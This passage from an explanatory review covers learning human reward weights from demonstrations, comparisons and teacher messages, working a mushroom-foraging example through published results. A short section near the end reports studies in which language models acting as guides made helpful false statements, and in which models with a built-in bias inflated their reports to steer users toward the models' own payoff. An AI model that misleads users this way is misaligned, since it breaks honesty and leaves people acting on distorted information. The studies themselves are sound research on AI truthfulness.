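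Comparing solid green with solid blue solves this problem. Texture cancels out, leaving a gap of 4, so the learner can calculate the new gap as 2 × 4 − 6 = 2. But the learner must know the sizes of the gaps to do this. The calculation subtracts an observed difference, which the cone condition doesn't allow, so a guide who never errs would have to answer a question that sets colour against texture.

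### Many tasks under supervision

Amin and colleagues ask how often a learner must make mistakes when it may be unable to choose what it sees and may have to act before it has enough information. In their problem, *repeated inverse reinforcement learning*, the person's weights stay the same across tasks, and each task adds its own reward, which the learner knows. For example, a driver cares about courtesy to pedestrians in every task, and the current task adds a reward for parking.

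Because the task reward is known, the guide's choices can show how much more one feature is worth than another, not just which is worth more. If the guide takes a solid green mushroom over a solid red one with a 1.5-point bonus, but not when the bonus is 2.5 points, then green must be worth between 1.5 and 2.5 points more than red.

If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find the rewards by binary search. Amin and colleagues give it an environment where, in every state, the person can either stay put or move to a reference state worth 0. The learner adds a bonus to each state's reward, and the person's choice there shows whether the total is above zero. The learner then adjusts each bonus to halve the range of possible rewards. With rewards between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine every state's reward to within 0.01. In general, the number of demonstrations needed for a precision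 of ε grows as log(1/ε). It doesn't depend on the number of states, because each demonstration shows the person's choice in all of them.

When the tasks come from outside, possibly from an adversary, the learner uses an *ellipsoid algorithm*. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around all the weight vectors that remain possible.

1. Start with every weight between −1 and 1, and draw the smallest ellipsoid around this cube.
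2. In each task, act as if the centre of the ellipsoid were the person's true weights.
3. If the action falls short of the best one by no more than ε, change nothing.
4. Otherwise the person shows her best action. The centre rated the learner's own action at least as highly, and the true weights do not, so the true weights must lie on one side of a plane through the centre.
5. Discard the half on the other side, draw the smallest ellipsoid around the half that is left, and continue.

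Each mistake shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d + 1))), where d is the number of weights. The volume has a lower limit because the algorithm never discards a vector within ε/2 of the truth in every coordinate. Comparing the starting volume with this limit gives at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, a bound that grows as d² log(d/ε).

This guarantee is of little use in the mushroom world. If we rescale the rewards to fit the theorem and count every wrong pick as a mistake, the bound for six weights is about 327 mistakes. A learner that memorised the right answer for each of the 84 patches would make at most 84. The bound is useful when there are too many menus to memorise. The earlier example with thirty weights and 59,049 options has about 34 trillion menus of three, and with a tolerance of 0.01 the bound is about 14,300 mistakes.

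Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than about d log(1/ε) mistakes. In the proof, an adversary offers one feature at a time, with a bonus set so that the learner has about a one-half chance of choosing correctly. In each round of d such tasks, the learner makes about d/2 mistakes and only halves its uncertainty about each weight. This lower bound is smaller than the upper bound by roughly a factor of d.

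This guarantee requires the person to check every proposal, notice whenever one falls short by more than ε, and know the best action herself. She also can't tell when to stop checking, because the bound limits only the total number of errors, not when they occur. An adversary could send a thousand easy tasks before one that exposes an error. The bound counts every error equally, even one as harmful as choosing a poisonous mushroom. Amin and colleagues reply that the person only has to judge whether a proposal is good enough, and that a shortfall she can't detect arguably shouldn't count as a mistake.

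A learner can sometimes act well in a particular new environment without fully identifying the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) considers experts who pursue the same reward in different environments, and assumes that the learner knows exactly how each expert behaves. Every reward that fits the existing experts produces optimal behaviour in the new environment if and only if watching another expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. This is a multi-step counterpart of the span condition, and it can also be checked by computing the rank of a matrix.

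Rolland and colleagues tested this in a grid world where wind pushes the agent. Because the agent can't influence the wind, no number of experts can identify the reward. But after watching experts under four different wind patterns, the learner could plan optimally under a new one. In a second test, which modeled a firm's investment decisions, the reward was again unidentifiable in general. It became fully identifiable once the learner could assume it was a linear function of three known features.

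### Coverage when answers are noisy

With a finite number of noisy answers, a new difference may lie in the span and still be very hard to estimate. In the repaired example, the learner calculates the gap between striped green and spotted blue from two other gaps. To estimate each of those with a standard error of 0.5, it needs about 1,620 answers for the gap of 6 and 227 for the gap of 4. The calculated gap then has a standard error of 1.1. Asking directly about striped green and spotted blue gives a standard error of 0.5 after 38 answers.

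Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turn this into a general bound. Their central quantity is the matrix Σ, the average of x·xᵀ over the compared pairs, which records how much the feature differences vary in each direction. If Σ is invertible, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the estimated gap for a new difference z is at most

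C · √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

where n is the number of answers and C is a constant. The last factor shrinks as answers accumulate, whatever they are about. The middle factor measures *coverage*, which is how well the differences in the feedback span the one that matters now. It is small if many compared pairs differed in the direction of z, and it grows without limit as such pairs become rare. The number γ is a lower limit on p(1 − p), the Fisher information in one answer, so very large gaps make the bound worse.

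*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines a related measure called *connectivity*. It is based on a ratio: how much two candidate rewards disagree about the compared pairs, divided by how much they disagree about the responses of interest. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take across all choices of the two rewards. It is zero in the green and blue example, because two rewards can agree on the only observed comparison and disagree about everything in the next valley.

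They tested the idea on four sets of human and AI preferences between language-model responses. For each set, they fitted a linear reward to 10,000 comparisons, using features from a fixed language model. They then tested all four rewards on comparisons from one of the sets, UltraFeedback, which covers general requests. The margin in the table is the typical size of the learned gaps.

| Training data | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Margin | Accuracy |
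|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF (largely safety) | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| SHP (Reddit comments) | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

SHP gave higher accuracy than both safety datasets despite its smaller margin, as Pukdee and colleagues would expect from its higher connectivity. But four datasets are not many, and HH-RLHF gave slightly lower accuracy than PKU-SafeRLHF despite having almost four times the connectivity. Another reward model supplied the correct answers for the test, so accuracy here means agreement with that model. In simulations with a known reward, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

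### Acting on a poorly covered estimate

Poor coverage is worse for a learner that chooses actions than for one that only predicts rewards. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimated reward tends to pick one whose reward it has overestimated, and the largest overestimates occur where coverage is poor.

Zhu and colleagues construct a case where more data of the same kind never helps. It has two relevant features, which we can call mould (reward weight −1) and scent (+0.1). There are four mushrooms, one with both features, one with only mould, one with only scent and one with neither. The one with only scent is the best. All but one of the n comparisons are between the two mouldy mushrooms, so they give information only about scent. In the remaining comparison, between the mushroom with only mould and the one with neither feature, the person wrongly picks the mouldy one with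 probability 0.27.

If she does, the best-fitting weight for mould is positive. The learner then picks a mouldy mushroom and loses at least 1 point. Further comparisons between the mouldy mushrooms can't correct this, so the average loss stays above 0.1 however large n gets.

A *pessimistic* learner avoids this problem. It keeps all the weight vectors that fit the answers reasonably well, scores each action by its lowest reward under any of them, and picks the action with the highest score. Mouldy mushrooms get low scores because a single answer leaves the weight of mould very uncertain, whereas there is plenty of evidence about the weight of scent. The loss now shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. More generally, the guarantee requires good coverage of only the best action, and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

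The learner has to measure these rewards relative to a reference action. Otherwise the two harmless directions in the mushroom world would make every mushroom look equally dangerous, because comparisons never reveal the value the colours share. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. They also see a form of pessimism in the usual practice of keeping a language model close to its original behaviour while training it on a learned reward.

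Pessimism can't replace missing information, though. Suppose the earlier learner, which knew only the gap of 6 between spotted green and striped blue, also knows that every weight lies between −2 and 2. The colour gap must then be between 2 and 4, so striped green could be anywhere from 2 points worse than spotted blue to 2 points better. If spotted blue is the reference action, the pessimistic learner wrongly sticks with it.

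Lazzati and Metelli recommend minimising the worst-case loss instead. In this example, choosing either mushroom could lose the learner 2 points, while tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1. They call this smallest achievable worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the task. It falls to zero after the comparison of solid green with solid blue. They note that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback and treat it as the true one. An earlier proposal gives only a yes-or-no answer on whether all the remaining rewards are equivalent for the task. Uninformativeness measures the remaining risk, so a designer can decide whether to accept it or collect more feedback.

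### Choosing the questions

If the learner can choose its own questions, it can fix poor coverage directly. One option, based on the bound of Zhu and colleagues, is to ask about the pair whose feature difference the data cover worst. After many comparisons of spotted green with striped blue, several pairs tie for worst covered, including striped green and spotted blue.

Ge and colleagues prove that, without noise, a learner that designs its own pairs can recover m weights to within ε after about m log(√m/ε) questions, even though passive data may never reveal them. Each question splits the remaining possibilities roughly in half along one direction. With noisy answers, the learner repeats each question and follows the majority, and if the vote is close, it concludes that the weights lie near the dividing line. But the learner must be able to construct options with almost any feature values,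 which nine mushrooms don't allow, and a person may struggle to judge artificial options.

Learning every weight may also take unnecessary questions. If only striped green and spotted blue mushrooms grow in the next valley, repeating one question a few dozen times is enough, and questions about red mushrooms don't help. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) use this principle to choose questions in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. Their learner draws pairs of weight vectors from its current beliefs and favors questions whose answers would leave such pairs in agreement about the options it will face later. The standard method instead picks the question that gives the most information about the weights as a whole.

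In the first test, the linear reward had 15 features, ten of which had a different distribution in the new setting. In another test, the learner could ask only about pairs of Reddit comments from a forum for veterinary questions, and then had to judge comments from a philosophy forum using features such as sentiment and readability. In both tests, the targeted questions produced rewards that agreed better with the true one in the new setting than the standard method's rewards did, for the same number of questions. A simulated person with random reward weights answered the questions, with an error rate of about 5%. The learner also needs a representative sample of the options it will face, which it doesn't have if the new setting has never been observed.

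## What a helpful teacher says: instructions, descriptions and exaggeration

A guide who knows the weights can choose what to tell the tourist instead of waiting for questions. If she has time for only one sentence, the best one depends on how the tourist will use it and how many patches the tourist will visit without her.

### How a literal learner acts on a message

Sumers and colleagues compare instructions, such as "take the spotted green one", with descriptions, such as "green is worth +2". The mushroom world has nine possible instructions, one for each mushroom. It has thirty possible descriptions, because the guide can give any of the six features any of five values from −2 to 2, whether or not the value is correct.

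A *literal learner* uses only the content of the message and doesn't consider why the guide chose it. Given an instruction, it takes the named mushroom if the patch has one and otherwise picks at random. Given a description, it rules out every weight vector inconsistent with it. "Green is worth +2" leaves 3,125 of the 15,625 possible vectors. Green is worth 2 in all of them, and each of the other five weights still averages 0. If the learner picks the mushroom with the highest expected reward and breaks ties at random, it takes a green mushroom whenever the patch has one.

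The *future reward* of a message is what the learner can expect to earn with it, averaged over all 84 patches. The spotted green mushroom is in 28 patches, and there the instruction earns 3 points. In the other 56 patches the learner picks at random among the remaining kinds, which average −3/8. The future reward of "take the spotted green one" is therefore

(28 × 3 − 56 × 3/8) / 84 = 0.75.

At least one green mushroom grows in 64 of the patches, and green mushrooms are worth 2 on average. In the other 20 patches the learner picks at random among red and blue ones, which average −1. The future reward of "green is worth +2" is therefore

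(64 × 2 − 20 × 1) / 84 = 1.29.

A learner with full knowledge would earn 1.75. The same calculation for other true messages gives:

| Message | Future reward |
|---|---|
| "green is worth +2" | 1.29 |
| "blue is worth −2" | 0.96 |
| "take the spotted green one" | 0.75 |
| "spots are worth +1" | 0.64 |
| "stripes are worth −1" | 0.48 |
| "take the spotted red one" | 0.25 |
| "red is worth 0" | 0 |

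The description of green is less exact than the instruction, since it doesn't help the learner choose between a spotted green mushroom and a striped green one. But it applies in more than twice as many patches. Praise for green also helps more than a warning about blue, although the two weights are equally large, because the praise narrows the choice to a third of the mushrooms and the warning narrows it only to two thirds.

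### The horizon

How much these averages should matter to the guide depends on the *horizon*, H, which is the number of patches in which the tourist will act on her message, including the present one. She can see the present patch, but the later ones are random draws. Sumers and colleagues assume that she chooses the message with the highest value of

(1/H) × present reward + (1 − 1/H) × future reward,

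where the present reward is what the learner can expect to earn in the patch she sees. At a horizon of 1 the guide supervises the tourist's only choice, so the future reward has no weight. At a very long horizon the present patch hardly counts. The horizon therefore measures how much autonomy the learner has.

Suppose the present patch holds a spotted green mushroom (+3), a striped green one (+1) and a solid blue one (−2). "Take the spotted green one" earns 3 points here. "Green is worth +2" leaves the learner with a tie between the two green mushrooms, so it earns 2 points on average. The guide's formula gives:

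| Horizon | "take the spotted green one" | "green is worth +2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.46 |

The description is better when the horizon is 3 or longer. The learner then makes at least two unsupervised choices, and the extra 0.54 points on each outweigh the point it loses in the first patch.

In other patches the guide has to choose between descriptions. One such patch has a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). "Spots are worth +1" leads the learner to the best mushroom and earns 1 point. "Blue is worth −2" leaves a tie between the two red mushrooms and earns 0.5 on average. "Green is worth +2" doesn't help, so the learner picks at random and loses 0.67 on average. With the future rewards from the first table, the guide should talk about spots at horizons of 1 and 2, about blue at 3 and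 4, and about green from 5 onwards. At a horizon of 1, "take the spotted red one" does as well as the description of spots.

The simulated guide of Sumers and colleagues went through the same sequence in a patch where the spotted red mushroom was best. At short horizons, the guide used instructions and descriptions that pointed to that mushroom. At longer horizons it warned about blue, and at the longest it described green, which was irrelevant to that patch.

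### Instructions against descriptions in simulation

Sumers and colleagues ran a nearly error-free guide on all 84 patches at horizons from 1 to 10. Their literal learner chose by softmax with β = 3, so it occasionally didn't take the mushroom with the highest estimated reward.

At a horizon of 1, a guide who could only give instructions earned the maximum of 1.75, since the guide can always name the best mushroom. A guide who could only give descriptions did nearly as well. In 75 of the 84 patches, the best mushroom has a colour or texture that neither of the others has, so the guide can single it out by praising that feature. In the other nine, the best mushroom shares its colour with one of the others and its texture with the other, as when spotted green is best and the others are striped green and spotted blue. If the learner breaks ties at random, the best available descriptions earn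 1.68 on average.

As the horizon lengthened, descriptions became more useful than instructions, and a guide who could use both eventually gave only descriptions. In the earlier workshop version of the simulation, Sumers and colleagues found that the guide gave only descriptions at every horizon above 2.

At long horizons, a guide limited to instructions has to weigh the present patch against later ones. An instruction's future reward is always a quarter of the named mushroom's value, so the guide can raise it only by naming a more valuable mushroom, even if none is growing nearby. In the patch with the two red mushrooms and the striped blue one, a guide who expects the tourist to visit five patches should say "take the spotted green one", even though the patch doesn't have one. The tourist then picks at random now and follows the advice later. In the simulations, guides with only instructions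 kept favouring the present patch even at a horizon of 10, and their learners did worse in other patches.

Sumers and colleagues repeated the simulation with different numbers of mushrooms per patch and found that the guide used instructions more often as the number grew. Unlike a description, an instruction can pick out one mushroom from nine. If all nine are on offer, the instruction "take the spotted green one" earns 3 points, while the best description earns 2.

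There is a second reason, which affects the future reward too. Bigger patches are more likely to contain the mushroom that the guide named:

| Mushrooms per patch | Future reward of "take the spotted green one" | Future reward of "green is worth +2" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.86 |
| 7 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

With seven or more mushrooms in every patch, the instruction is better at any horizon. So the advantage of descriptions comes from novelty as much as from autonomy. A learner can rely on a good instruction only if it will keep meeting the same option. Flights are an extreme case. If each menu shows three of the 59,049 possible combinations from the earlier example, a given combination appears about once in 20,000 menus, so an instruction to book it is almost useless afterwards.

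These results also depend on the simulated guide knowing the weights, the horizon and how often each patch occurs, and on the learner understanding every word she uses. The guide also sends only one message. With two, she could point to the spotted green mushroom and then explain what green is worth, and the conflict would mostly disappear.

### Three teachers in a signaling bandit

The guide's formula contains no term for truth, so if "spots are worth +2" earns the tourist more than "spots are worth +1", the guide should say it even though it is false. People who study language have long asked whether real speakers do this. The philosopher Paul Grice listed truthfulness and relevance among the maxims that speakers follow in conversation, and the two can conflict. As an example, Liu and colleagues note that people often round the time to the nearest five minutes, but give the exact minute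 to someone setting a watch.

The standard game for studying communication, the philosopher David Lewis's *signaling game*, can't separate these motives. The speaker knows which one of several actions is right, and the others have no reward, so the true message is also the one that gets the listener to do the right thing. In 2021, Sumers and colleagues combined Lewis's game with a contextual bandit and called the result a *signaling bandit*. In this version, every action has its own reward, and the speaker can't name an action but can only state the weight of one feature. As a result, a statement can be true but useless in the current state, or false but useful.

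They compared three simulated teachers, each with a different aim:

- The *belief-oriented* teacher wants the learner's beliefs to be accurate. Under a uniform prior all true statements are equally informative, so it picks one of the six at random.
- The *action-oriented* teacher finds the best action in view and makes the learner as likely as possible to take that one.
- The *combined* teacher maximises the learner's expected reward over all the actions in view. This is the guide's aim from the horizon formula.

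Each teacher chose its statement by softmax, and the learner was again literal, with β = 3. Sumers and colleagues first let the teachers see only the three actions the learner would choose from, then all nine. The last column shows the learner's average reward over all 84 states.

| Teacher | Actions in view | True statements | Reward in the state in view | Reward across states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
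| belief-oriented | 3 | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| action-oriented | 3 | 33% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| combined | 3 | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| action-oriented | 9 | 44% | – | 0.75 |
| combined | 9 | 53% | – | 0.95 |

With only one state in view, the combined teacher's learner earned more than twice as much reward in that state as the truthful teacher's learner, and nearly two thirds of the combined teacher's statements were false. Across states, its learner did slightly worse than the truthful teacher's.

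But the truthful teacher is a weak standard, because two of its six statements, those about red and solid, do not change the learner's behaviour, and it makes them as often as the useful ones.

The action-oriented teacher did worse than the combined one because it ignored everything except the best action. In one state from Sumers and colleagues' 2021 study, where the actions were coloured shapes, the best option was a red circle and the learner also needed to avoid a blue square. The action-oriented teacher got the learner to the red circle 74% of the time, against 63% for the combined teacher. But the combined teacher kept the learner away from the blue square and earned more reward, 0.48 against 0.46.

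### Why false statements pay in one state

One reason to exaggerate is that the learner doesn't always choose the mushroom it believes is best, and exaggeration makes it do so more often. In the earlier patch of spotted red (+1), solid red (0) and striped blue (−3) mushrooms, a softmax learner with β = 3 that hears "spots are worth +1" takes the spotted red mushroom 91% of the time and earns 0.77 on average. If it hears "spots are worth +2" instead, it takes that mushroom 99.5% of the time and earns 0.99.

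By itself, this kind of exaggeration does no harm in other patches. If the learner hears nothing else, its future reward is 0.56 after the true statement and 0.64 after the false one, because spotted mushrooms are better than average and the exaggeration makes the learner pick them more consistently. It does harm when the learner combines the false weight with other knowledge. If the learner has all the other weights right but believes that spots are worth +2, it will rate a spotted red mushroom as highly as a solid green one, even though the solid green one is worth a point more.

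Other false statements do harm immediately. Suppose the patch holds striped green (+1), solid red (0) and solid blue (−2) mushrooms. The true statement "green is worth +2" and the false statement "stripes are worth +2" both lead to the striped green mushroom, so a teacher who considers only this patch has no reason to prefer the true one. In other states, the true statement has a future reward of about 1.3 and the false one −0.64, because stripes usually mark the worst mushrooms. A teacher who considers only one state makes many false statements like this, praising whatever feature happens to distinguish the best option.

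The teacher also gains less from false statements than their share suggests. Only 6 of the 30 possible statements are true, so a teacher who spoke at random would tell the truth 20% of the time, and the combined teacher's softmax (with β = 2) spreads its choices over many statements that are almost equally useful. A learner that always takes the best-looking mushroom and breaks ties at random earns 1.66 on average when it hears the best true statement in each patch, and 1.68 when it hears the best statement of any kind. A false statement is strictly better in only 3 of the 84 patches. In one of these, which holds solid green, striped green and spotted red mushrooms, the false statement "solid is worth +1" singles out the solid green mushroom, and no true statement does.

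### Why a wider view brings more truth

When the teacher has to consider all nine mushrooms, a statement is useful only if it helps the learner choose well among all of them. A learner who hears "stripes are worth +2" now picks mushrooms that average −1, so that statement is no longer useful. A learner who hears "solid is worth +1" picks mushrooms that average 0, no better than chance. The useful statements give green or spots a positive value, or blue or stripes a negative one. These at least have the right sign, and the most useful of them, "green is worth +2", is true.

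With the simulation's settings, about 40% of the combined teacher's statements are "green is worth +2". Another 24% are "green is worth +1", which is false but almost as useful. More than half of the teacher's false statements are therefore understatements that hardly mislead the learner, so it earns 0.95 even though only 53% of the teacher's statements are true.

Sumers and colleagues also looked at teachers who never make a mistake. With all nine actions in view, the perfect combined teacher is always truthful and says only "green is worth +2". Its learner earns 1.28 across states. The perfect action-oriented teacher cares only about the spotted green mushroom, so it is indifferent between "green is worth +2" and the false "spots are worth +2", and its learner earns 0.96. With one state in view, even the perfect combined teacher makes false statements about half the time.

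The perfect teacher is honest partly because it has no room to exaggerate. The scale of permitted statements stops at 2, and green is already worth 2. If the teacher could say "green is worth +5", it would gain a little, for the same reason that "spots are worth +2" beats "spots are worth +1". A wider view removes the statements that point the wrong way. But it gives a teacher that maximizes only reward no reason to get the numbers right, and a learner needs the right numbers to combine several messages.

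### What people say

People seem to care about the truth for its own sake. In the 2022 study of horizons, the 99 people who acted as guides almost always chose true descriptions, though Sumers and colleagues had predicted that they would exaggerate.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, tested this directly with two experiments on people. Their model gives a speaker both motives. She values a statement at

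λ × (the learner's expected reward) + (1 − λ) × (+1 if it is true, −1 if it is false),

less any cost of producing it. At λ = 0 she cares only about truth, and at λ = 1 only about the learner's reward.

In the first experiment, participants played the guide and chose one of the thirty statements for a tourist facing three mushrooms. In the second, they saw a single statement and moved a slider between saying it and staying silent. Some participants received neutral instructions, some heard that they should focus on truth, and others that they should focus on being helpful. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, part of a library of formalised theories of language, lists the values of λ that fitted best:

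| Participants' instructions | λ when choosing a statement | λ when judging a statement |
|---|---|---|
| focus on truth | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| neutral | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| focus on helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Neither motive alone explains what people did under neutral instructions. The formula also shows roughly how much a lie must help the tourist to be worthwhile. Replacing a true statement with a false one lowers the formula's value by 2 × (1 − λ), so at λ = 0.55 the tourist must gain more than 1.6 points from the lie. This threshold falls to 0.35 points at λ = 0.85 and rises to 3.7 at λ = 0.35.

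A guide who can choose any statement seldom has to choose between being truthful and being helpful. In the tie-breaking version of the game, the best false statement never beats the best true one by more than half a point, so an error-free guide with λ = 0.55 would never lie. In the second experiment, however, participants can only say "red is worth +1" or stay silent, so when that statement is false they have no true and helpful alternative. In the patch with two red mushrooms and a striped blue one, the false statement keeps the tourist away from the blue mushroom and raises the expected reward from −0.67 to 0.5.

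A true statement can also lead to a bad choice. Suppose a patch has striped green (+1), solid red (0) and spotted blue (−1) mushrooms. The statement "spots are worth +1" is true, but it leads the tourist to the spotted blue mushroom, the worst of the three, so saying nothing would be better.

When truth and usefulness conflicted, people given neutral instructions were more willing to make a false statement the more it helped the tourist, with no fixed point at which one motive took over. They also preferred positive statements to negative ones more than truth and usefulness could explain, so Linglib's version of the model adds a penalty for negative statements.

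*Truthfulness and relevance* (Wilson and Sperber, 2002) argues that no norm of literal truth governs conversation, and that metaphor, exaggeration and loose talk cause so little trouble because listeners expect relevance. The experiments show that people give truth some weight of its own in a task where a helpful lie carries no penalty. Linglib treats the relevance view as refuted, because the view predicts λ = 1 if relevance means the listener's expected reward. That conclusion is premature, since expected reward is only one of several ways to define relevance, and a game with numerical weights leaves little room for metaphor.

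The difference between 0.55 and 1 affects what a learner can infer from a stated weight. If guides cared only about reward, the weight would reliably show whether a feature raises or lowers reward, but it would be poor evidence of how much. Since people mostly keep to the true values, the size is informative too, at least when the guide has something both true and useful to say.

### Language models as guides

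Liu and colleagues gave the guide's role to seven language models in 2024. The models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful. A model can fail by saying false things or by saying true things that don't help, and fitting λ separates these two tendencies, which ordinary tests of honesty don't do.

When the models could choose any of the thirty statements, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were always truthful and generally helpful. Two open models, Llama 2 and Mixtral, were more truthful and more helpful with training on human feedback than without it.

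Asking models to reason before answering raised λ from 0.50 to 0.85 in the trained version of Mixtral and from 0.68 to 0.90 in the trained version of Llama 2. Most models said more false things after reasoning, and far more of their false statements were helpful to the tourist. Their written reasoning focused on which mushroom the tourist should take. GPT-4 stayed truthful, so the task did not require saying false things.

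Liu and colleagues then repeated, with language models, the experiment in which speakers chose whether to make a statement or stay silent. With a neutral prompt and reasoning before it answered, GPT-4 Turbo made no false statements, however useful, and made true ones only when they helped. When the prompt told it to focus on helpfulness, it sometimes made useful false statements, much as people had done under neutral instructions. Weaker models responded erratically. The trained version of Mixtral became less truthful when the prompt asked for honesty.

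A third experiment replaced the mushrooms with houses in a new town or dishes in a restaurant but kept the same weights. Honesty influenced the GPT models' choices more in these settings, and without reasoning almost nothing else did. A value of λ measured on mushrooms therefore doesn't carry over to choosing houses.

Later work studies advisers whose interests differ from the user's. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to the user, who then picks a number. The user wants to match the true number, while the adviser wants the pick to exceed it by a fixed amount, called the *bias*. Economic theory predicts that such an adviser will be vague. If the user expects exaggeration, the most informative message the adviser can credibly send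 is a range, and the ranges widen as the bias grows. At a bias of 0.12, only two ranges are left, roughly "low" and "high".

The models typically reported a precise number, the true one plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum, and at a bias of zero the models reported the true number exactly. Prompts that stressed honesty or the adviser's own payoff made a negligible difference, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had responded to similar prompts in the mushroom game.

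The two games are too different to show that newer models are harder to steer, because a false statement about a mushroom helps the tourist, while an inflated number helps only the adviser. But the 2026 game clearly shows that the effect of exaggeration depends on the listener. Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored the messages with a decoder fitted to each model's past reports. The decoder could subtract the constant bias and recover the true number, so the adviser gained nothing by exaggerating. A learner that took the inflated number literally would have done what the adviser wanted.

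## Inferring the reward from why the teacher said it

So far the learner has taken every message literally. If the guide says "take the spotted blue one" in a patch of three blue mushrooms, a literal learner takes it, and afterwards knows only to take any other spotted blue mushroom it meets. A person would also conclude that the guide thinks spots are better than stripes or a solid cap, because the three mushrooms differ only in texture. The message doesn't say this, so the person infers it by considering why the guide chose this message and not another, which linguists call *pragmatic* inference.

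### The Rational Speech Acts model

Frank and Goodman proposed the most common mathematical model of pragmatic inference, *Rational Speech Acts*, in 2012. Written for a message u about the weights w, it has three steps:

1. The literal learner rules out every w for which the message is false: L₀(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true of w, and 0 otherwise.
2. The teacher anticipates the literal learner and picks a message by softmax on its usefulness U: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β U(u, w)).
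3. The pragmatic learner inverts the teacher with Bayes' rule: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) × P(w).

In the original model, a message is more useful the more probable it makes the truth to a literal listener, so U = ln L₀(w | u). Suppose Alice has eaten either all of the cookies or only some, with equal probability, and she says "I ate some of the cookies". This is literally true in both cases, so the literal listener stays at 50%. But if Alice had eaten them all, she could have said "all", which would have raised the literal listener's probability of the truth to 100%. With β = 1, she would have said "some" only a third of the time in that case. If she had eaten only some, she would always have said "some". The pragmatic listener therefore gives "some but not all" a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3) = 75%.

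Sumers and colleagues keep the three steps but change U to the reward the literal learner earns, which is given by the guide's horizon formula from the previous section. Instructions aren't true or false of any weights, so the first step for an instruction is the literal learner's usual response to it.

### An instruction as evidence about the weights

The patch has a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). The guide says "take the spotted red one". To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume she can only give instructions, never makes mistakes and thinks only of this patch.

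A learner that knows this keeps the weight vectors that make the spotted red mushroom the best of the three. Spotted must be worth more than solid, and red and spotted together must be worth more than blue and striped together. Ignoring ties, 3,585 of the 15,625 possible vectors meet both conditions. Averaged over these, spotted is worth +1.26, red +0.53, green 0, blue and striped −0.53 each, and solid −0.87. The learner wrongly ranks striped above solid, because the striped mushroom in the patch was also blue and could have lost for that reason. Even so, it averages 0.85 points over all 84 patches, compared with 0.25 for a literal learner given the same instruction.

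The same words would mean something else from a guide with a very long horizon, who would name the best of all nine mushrooms whether or not it grew in this patch. A learner that assumes such a guide will wrongly conclude that red is the best colour, when the guide named red only because the patch had no green mushrooms. The table gives each learner's future reward after this instruction and after the one about the three blue mushrooms.

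| Instruction | Also in the patch | Literal learner | Learner assuming horizon 1 | Learner assuming a very long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "take the spotted red one" | solid red, striped blue | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| "take the spotted blue one" | solid blue, striped blue | −0.25 | 0.64 | −0.46 |

In the second patch, assuming too long a horizon is worse than making no inference. The learner decides that blue is the best colour because the guide recommended a blue mushroom, even though she had nothing else to recommend.

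Sumers and colleagues found the same problem in their workshop simulations, where the guide could use both instructions and descriptions and considered only the present patch. A learner that correctly assumed the guide had a horizon of 1 gained a lot from pragmatic inference. Learners that assumed longer horizons overgeneralised and did worse than the literal learner.

### What a description leaves out

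A description is also evidence about features it doesn't mention. If a guide with a long horizon chooses to talk about green, the textures probably matter less, since she would otherwise have talked about them. In the simulations of Sumers and colleagues, a learner that heard "green is worth +2" inferred that no texture was likely to be worth +2 or −2. The literal learner leaves the probabilities of those values unchanged.

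The same reasoning makes the learner less sure of the weight that the guide did mention. The simulated guide chooses its messages only for the reward they lead to, so it may exaggerate. After hearing "spots are worth +1", the pragmatic learner still treats +2 as quite plausible. This mattered when the messages came from people.

### Inferring the horizon and the weights together

A learner usually doesn't know how far ahead the teacher is thinking. Sumers and colleagues suggest treating the horizon H as a second unknown. For a message u in state s, the learner computes

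L₁(w | s, u) ∝ Σ_H S₁(u | w, s, H) × P(H) × P(w).

It calculates how likely the message is under every combination of horizon and weights, then adds up the results over the horizons. In the simulations, the possible horizons were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10, with equal prior probability.

This works because the type of message gives evidence about the guide's horizon. Guides favour instructions when their horizon is short and descriptions when it is long. In the patch with the two red mushrooms and the striped blue one, both "take the spotted red one" and "spots are worth +1" lead to the same mushroom. The instruction suggests a short horizon, so the learner treats it mainly as a comparison of the three mushrooms in view. The description suggests a horizon above 1, so the learner generalises from it more freely. The learner's conclusions are more cautious than if it knew the horizon, but it avoids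 the large errors of assuming the wrong one.

### The guide experiment

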